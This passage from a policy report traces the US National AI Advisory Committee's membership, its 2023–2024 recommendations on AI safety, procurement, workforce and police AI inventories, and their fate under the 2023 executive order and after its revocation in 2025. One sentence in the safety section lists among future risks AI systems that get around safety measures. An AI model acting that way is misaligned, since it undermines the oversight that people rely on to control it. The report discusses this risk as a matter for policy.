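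The rules on financial disclosure and recusal offered some protection, and members sometimes stepped aside. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from the February 2024 vote on listing common commercial products in agencies' AI inventories. Ayanna Howard, a dean at Ohio State University, recused herself from the vote on sensitive police tools. The minutes give no reason for either recusal. It is unclear whether Chakraborty ever recused himself.

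Recusal deals with financial conflicts, but it can't remove a shared outlook. Someone who has spent years building products may sincerely prefer flexible guidance to fixed rules, and a committee with many such people may share that preference. But members' employers were an imperfect guide to their views. O'Sullivan ran a company and signed the joint statement, and Montgomery, an IBM executive, wrote that companies should in some cases ask whether to build a technology at all.

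The mix of members made it harder for any one company to control the outcome. But recommendations needed a majority, and about half the members came from companies or their trade association. The four members who wanted a firmer commitment to rights could publish their disagreement, but to change the committee's advice they had to persuade colleagues from industry, as they did at least in part in October 2023.

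## Later recommendations and what the government did

After May 2023, NAIAC met nearly every month and issued short papers on single subjects instead of saving its advice for an annual report. By May 2024 it had passed 18 formal recommendations, according to its own impact summary, and it added one more that September.

Chakraborty was a member for the first ten. NAIAC's archived web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, says his service ended in January 2024, but the February voting roll still included his name. The table uses the dates in NIST's archive.

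| Subject | While Chakraborty was a member | After he had left |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Rapid response team (October 2023); risks of widely available generative AI (October); adverse event reporting (November); AI Safety Institute (December) | AI safety (May 2024) |
| Procurement | Making procurement a priority (October 2023) | Authority and resources for agencies (May 2024) |
| Literacy and careers | Second-chance skills (October 2023); AI literacy (November); lifelong careers (November) | None |
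| Rights and public reporting | Rights-respecting use of the AI RMF (October 2023) | Two on AI inventories (February 2024); public use policies (February); summary reporting (May); civil rights data (May); field tests of police tools (September) |
| Other | Emerging economies (August 2023) | AI for science (May 2024) |

### Safety

In October 2023 the committee proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team. The team would keep a current list of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, test models, and coordinate the response to failures such as a system leaking its users' information. It would also study slower dangers, including AI's effect on the stability of financial markets. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) argued that incident databases, company pledges and one-off testing events were useful but too piecemeal to do this job.

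The committee modeled its proposal on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency set up in the 1980s to handle attacks on the early internet. That team had basic capabilities within months because it was housed at a federally funded research center. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to lead sponsorship of an AI version at an existing center, with support from agencies such as Defense or Energy. This would let a single team handle both commercial failures and classified threats, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The committee did not specify a budget, and it relied on voluntary commitments and incentives to get companies to take part.

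In November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot of adverse event reporting, in which developers, organizations using AI and members of the public could report harm from AI systems already in use. Because the pilot would collect only what people notice and report, it would probably be better at revealing new kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are.

These proposals came during a public argument over existential risk from advanced AI. In a statement that October, the committee said such arguments "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", or crowd out opportunities that benefit society. The committee did not dismiss the danger, and the same month it published findings on future risks, including malicious use, AI that gets around safety measures, and catastrophes such as the destabilization of democracy, according to NAIAC's second-year report.

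In December 2023 the committee addressed the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST that would develop ways to test and evaluate AI. NIST was also forming a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the consortium's voluntary work valuable but said the institute's own staff should lead the most sensitive research. That would take "hard funding" for full-time researchers and computing power. The committee cited the United Kingdom's initial £100 million for a similar institute and US research centers with budgets of around $100 million or more, but it did not name a sum.

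Chakraborty had left by the time the committee returned to the subject in May 2024. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) drew on two panels with 15 experts that March and argued for a broad definition of safety. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin has made a technical error. A language model that helps a criminal write phishing emails may have no technical fault, but the result is still unsafe. Testing a model on its own would miss the second kind of harm, which depends on who uses the model and where.

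The committee found that research on AI safety was limited. Safety made up about 2 percent of AI research worldwide, and 86 percent of generative AI evaluations covered what a system could do rather than how people used it or how it affected society. The committee considered the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative at that point but wanted the government to prepare for them. It recommended that the institute cover near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and technical and social failures, and that several agencies fund the research.

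Janet Haven and Liz O'Sullivan, who had pressed for a rights-based approach the year before, helped prepare this paper with members from IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stanford. Under their definition, discrimination was a safety failure, so a safety institute would have to deal with it. But such a broad definition does little to help a small institute decide what to do first.

### Procurement, skills and public reporting

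The Year One report had put off a full review of how agencies buy AI. In October 2023 the committee advised all agencies to prioritize AI procurement and include it in their presidential transition plans. In May 2024 it called for giving agencies more authority and resources to try new ways of buying AI responsibly.

The advice on skills went further than the Year One workforce theme, which had offered little to people outside government. The "second chance" proposal of October 2023 was based on evidence that generative AI helps mid-range performers most in tasks such as writing, perhaps enough to close the gap with top performers. The committee reasoned that adults who needed a new start could get better jobs if employers also hired for skills, and it wanted a large national program to support them. In November it proposed a campaign for older workers, veterans and caregivers, with industry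 partnerships to create routes into work.

The AI literacy campaign, also proposed in November, would use schools, public sessions and social media, with a structure modeled on the Biden administration's digital equity program. None of these three proposals dealt with income for people who lost their jobs. By spring 2024 the workforce group was planning to look at that, including how workers could get the money and time to prepare for a changing economy.

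The proposals on public reporting came mainly from the law enforcement subcommittee, and all came after Chakraborty's service. In February 2024 the committee voted to recommend narrowing two exceptions that let agencies leave police tools out of their AI inventories, and requiring public policies on the use of high-risk AI. In May it recommended that agencies also publish summary reports on that use. Together, these measures would let an outsider learn which tools an agency had, what rules applied to them and how the agency used them.

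### Comparing the advice with the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about six months after the committee presented its final Year One draft. The committee later claimed that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations", and NIST (2024) repeated the sentence in a June 2024 presentation. NIST ran the committee, so its presentation does not independently confirm the claim.

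| Year One proposal | What the order did | How close |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in each agency | Required a Chief AI Officer in each agency | Close match |
| An Emerging Technology Council | Created a White House AI Council | Similar purpose, narrower subject |
| An AI RMF pilot in at least three agencies | Promoted use of the framework | Resemblance |
| A national AI research resource | Launched a pilot | Close match |
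| Fewer barriers for skilled immigrants | Ordered a review of immigration routes | Resemblance |

The requirement for agency AI chiefs is the best example of a committee recommendation that matches the order. Under both, an official in each agency would promote useful AI and manage its risks. The order did not create the government-wide Chief Responsible AI Officer that the committee had also wanted.

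The White House AI Council would coordinate agencies' AI policies, which was much of what the committee had asked for. But the Emerging Technology Council that the committee proposed would also have covered other technologies.

The order matched the committee's recommendation on the AI RMF less closely than the committee suggested. It directed Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and Commerce to write a companion guide for generative AI. The committee described the order as calling on agencies, including these two, to adopt the framework. But neither task was the trial inside agencies that the committee had proposed, and an agency can promote a framework without learning whether it works.

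The order directed Homeland Security to clarify and modernize immigration routes for people with extraordinary ability, holders of advanced degrees and startup founders. The committee's main examples had been the H-1B visa cap and the country quotas for permanent residency. Congress sets those limits, so the President could not remove them by executive order.

The committee's second-year report matches other recommendations with government actions that fit them even less closely. It pairs the proposal for a degree-granting digital academy with an instruction to identify talent needs and speed up hiring, and the proposal for an international climate coalition with Energy Department partnerships on AI models for science, energy and national security. These actions concern the same subjects as the recommendations but would not carry them out.

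The committee counted the joint statement by Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale as a "NAIAC action", though the four had written it because the committee would not go as far as they wanted. The statement has a counterpart in a memo OMB issued on 28 March 2024, which listed uses of AI that agencies should presume affect people's rights or safety and required impact assessments and other checks before an agency used them. For federal agencies, the memo was much closer to the rights advocates' position than the voluntary AI RMF was, but it did not cover private employers' use of AI.

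### Why a match does not prove influence

The AI Safety Institute shows the problem most clearly, because the committee's advice cannot have caused a decision that the government announced a month earlier. NIST reported in early November 2023 that the government had announced the institute at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit. The committee recommended implementing it in December, in a paper that already discussed the institute's plans. The second-year report then summarized the advice as a call to create an institute inside NIST and noted that the White House had "now" implemented it.

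The more original part of the December advice was about funding, where the results were much weaker. Congress provided $10 million to set up the institute in fiscal year 2024, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, far less than any of the budgets the committee had cited as examples.

The research resource is also hard to credit to NAIAC. The order described its pilot as consistent with the recommendations of the National AI Research Resource Task Force, a separate body that had written the plan NAIAC endorsed. NAIAC's support may have helped, but the order would probably have contained much the same provision without it.

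The evidence that the committee influenced the order is stronger for the agency AI chiefs, because the committee had already made a specific proposal very similar to what the order contained. Officials could still have reached the idea independently or heard it from others, and an account from someone who drafted the order would be much better evidence than the similarity. The committee also said that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited its work as a foundation. An explicit citation is stronger evidence than similarity, but it relates to the bill, not to the White House's actions.

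### What survived after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. This removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council, but several policies the committee had claimed as successes did not depend on the order alone.

**Agency AI chiefs.** In April 2025 OMB replaced the March 2024 memo with M-25-21. OMB told agencies to keep or appoint a Chief AI Officer and gave these officials a stronger role in speeding up the use of AI. It also kept impact assessments and testing for "high-impact" uses. The policy that most closely matched a committee recommendation therefore remained in place under a new president, though with more emphasis on adoption.

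The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In March 2026, NIST listed the center's priorities as spreading AI through the US economy, supporting adoption of US AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping US systems secure and protected from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None of these covers discrimination or the wider social effects the committee had wanted the institute to study. NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium and changed its scope, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*.

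The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported building a lasting operation for the research resource, to connect researchers with computing power and data. This was one of the few ideas that both administrations backed.

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) nine months before the order, so the revocation left it in place as voluntary guidance. The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These deletions would move it further from the rights-respecting version that NAIAC recommended in October 2023.

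### Whether the committee still exists

NAIAC approved a draft report for the new Trump administration at an online meeting on 28 January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. The draft (NAIAC, 2025) covered ten focus areas, linked its proposals to executive orders from Trump's first term, and made US competitiveness its first priority.

Much of the advice was familiar, including a national literacy campaign, full staffing for NAIIO and more money for the AI Safety Institute. New ideas included a "GI Bill" for AI skills and a system for evaluating AI models that would build on the government's security approvals for cloud services. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that the final version would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary before going to the White House.

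No public meeting after 28 January 2025 has come to light. The terms of the 23 remaining original members ended that April, and the only other members on the archived list were four people appointed in September 2024 for three years. Four members alone would not meet the minimum of nine set by NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), which also calls for at least two meetings a year.

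The Commerce Department may have made appointments since then. A Federal Register notice in April 2025 invited nominations, and NIST later said in a notice that members might advise on subjects in the AI Action Plan. But NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings and told readers to write in for the names of current members. It is therefore unclear whether the committee has enough members to function.

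NAIAC still appears to exist in law. The U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to establish it, and its charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it sooner. This gives it more protection than many advisory bodies have. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its own AI Safety and Security Board in January 2025 (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). By July 2026 the administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees (NPR, *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, 2026), but there is no sign that it formally ended NAIAC. Congress could still change the committee's position. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to inform work on renewing the National AI Initiative Act (House Science Committee, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan*, 2026).

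The White House has turned to other advisers. Its new AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to consider how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force would commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology.
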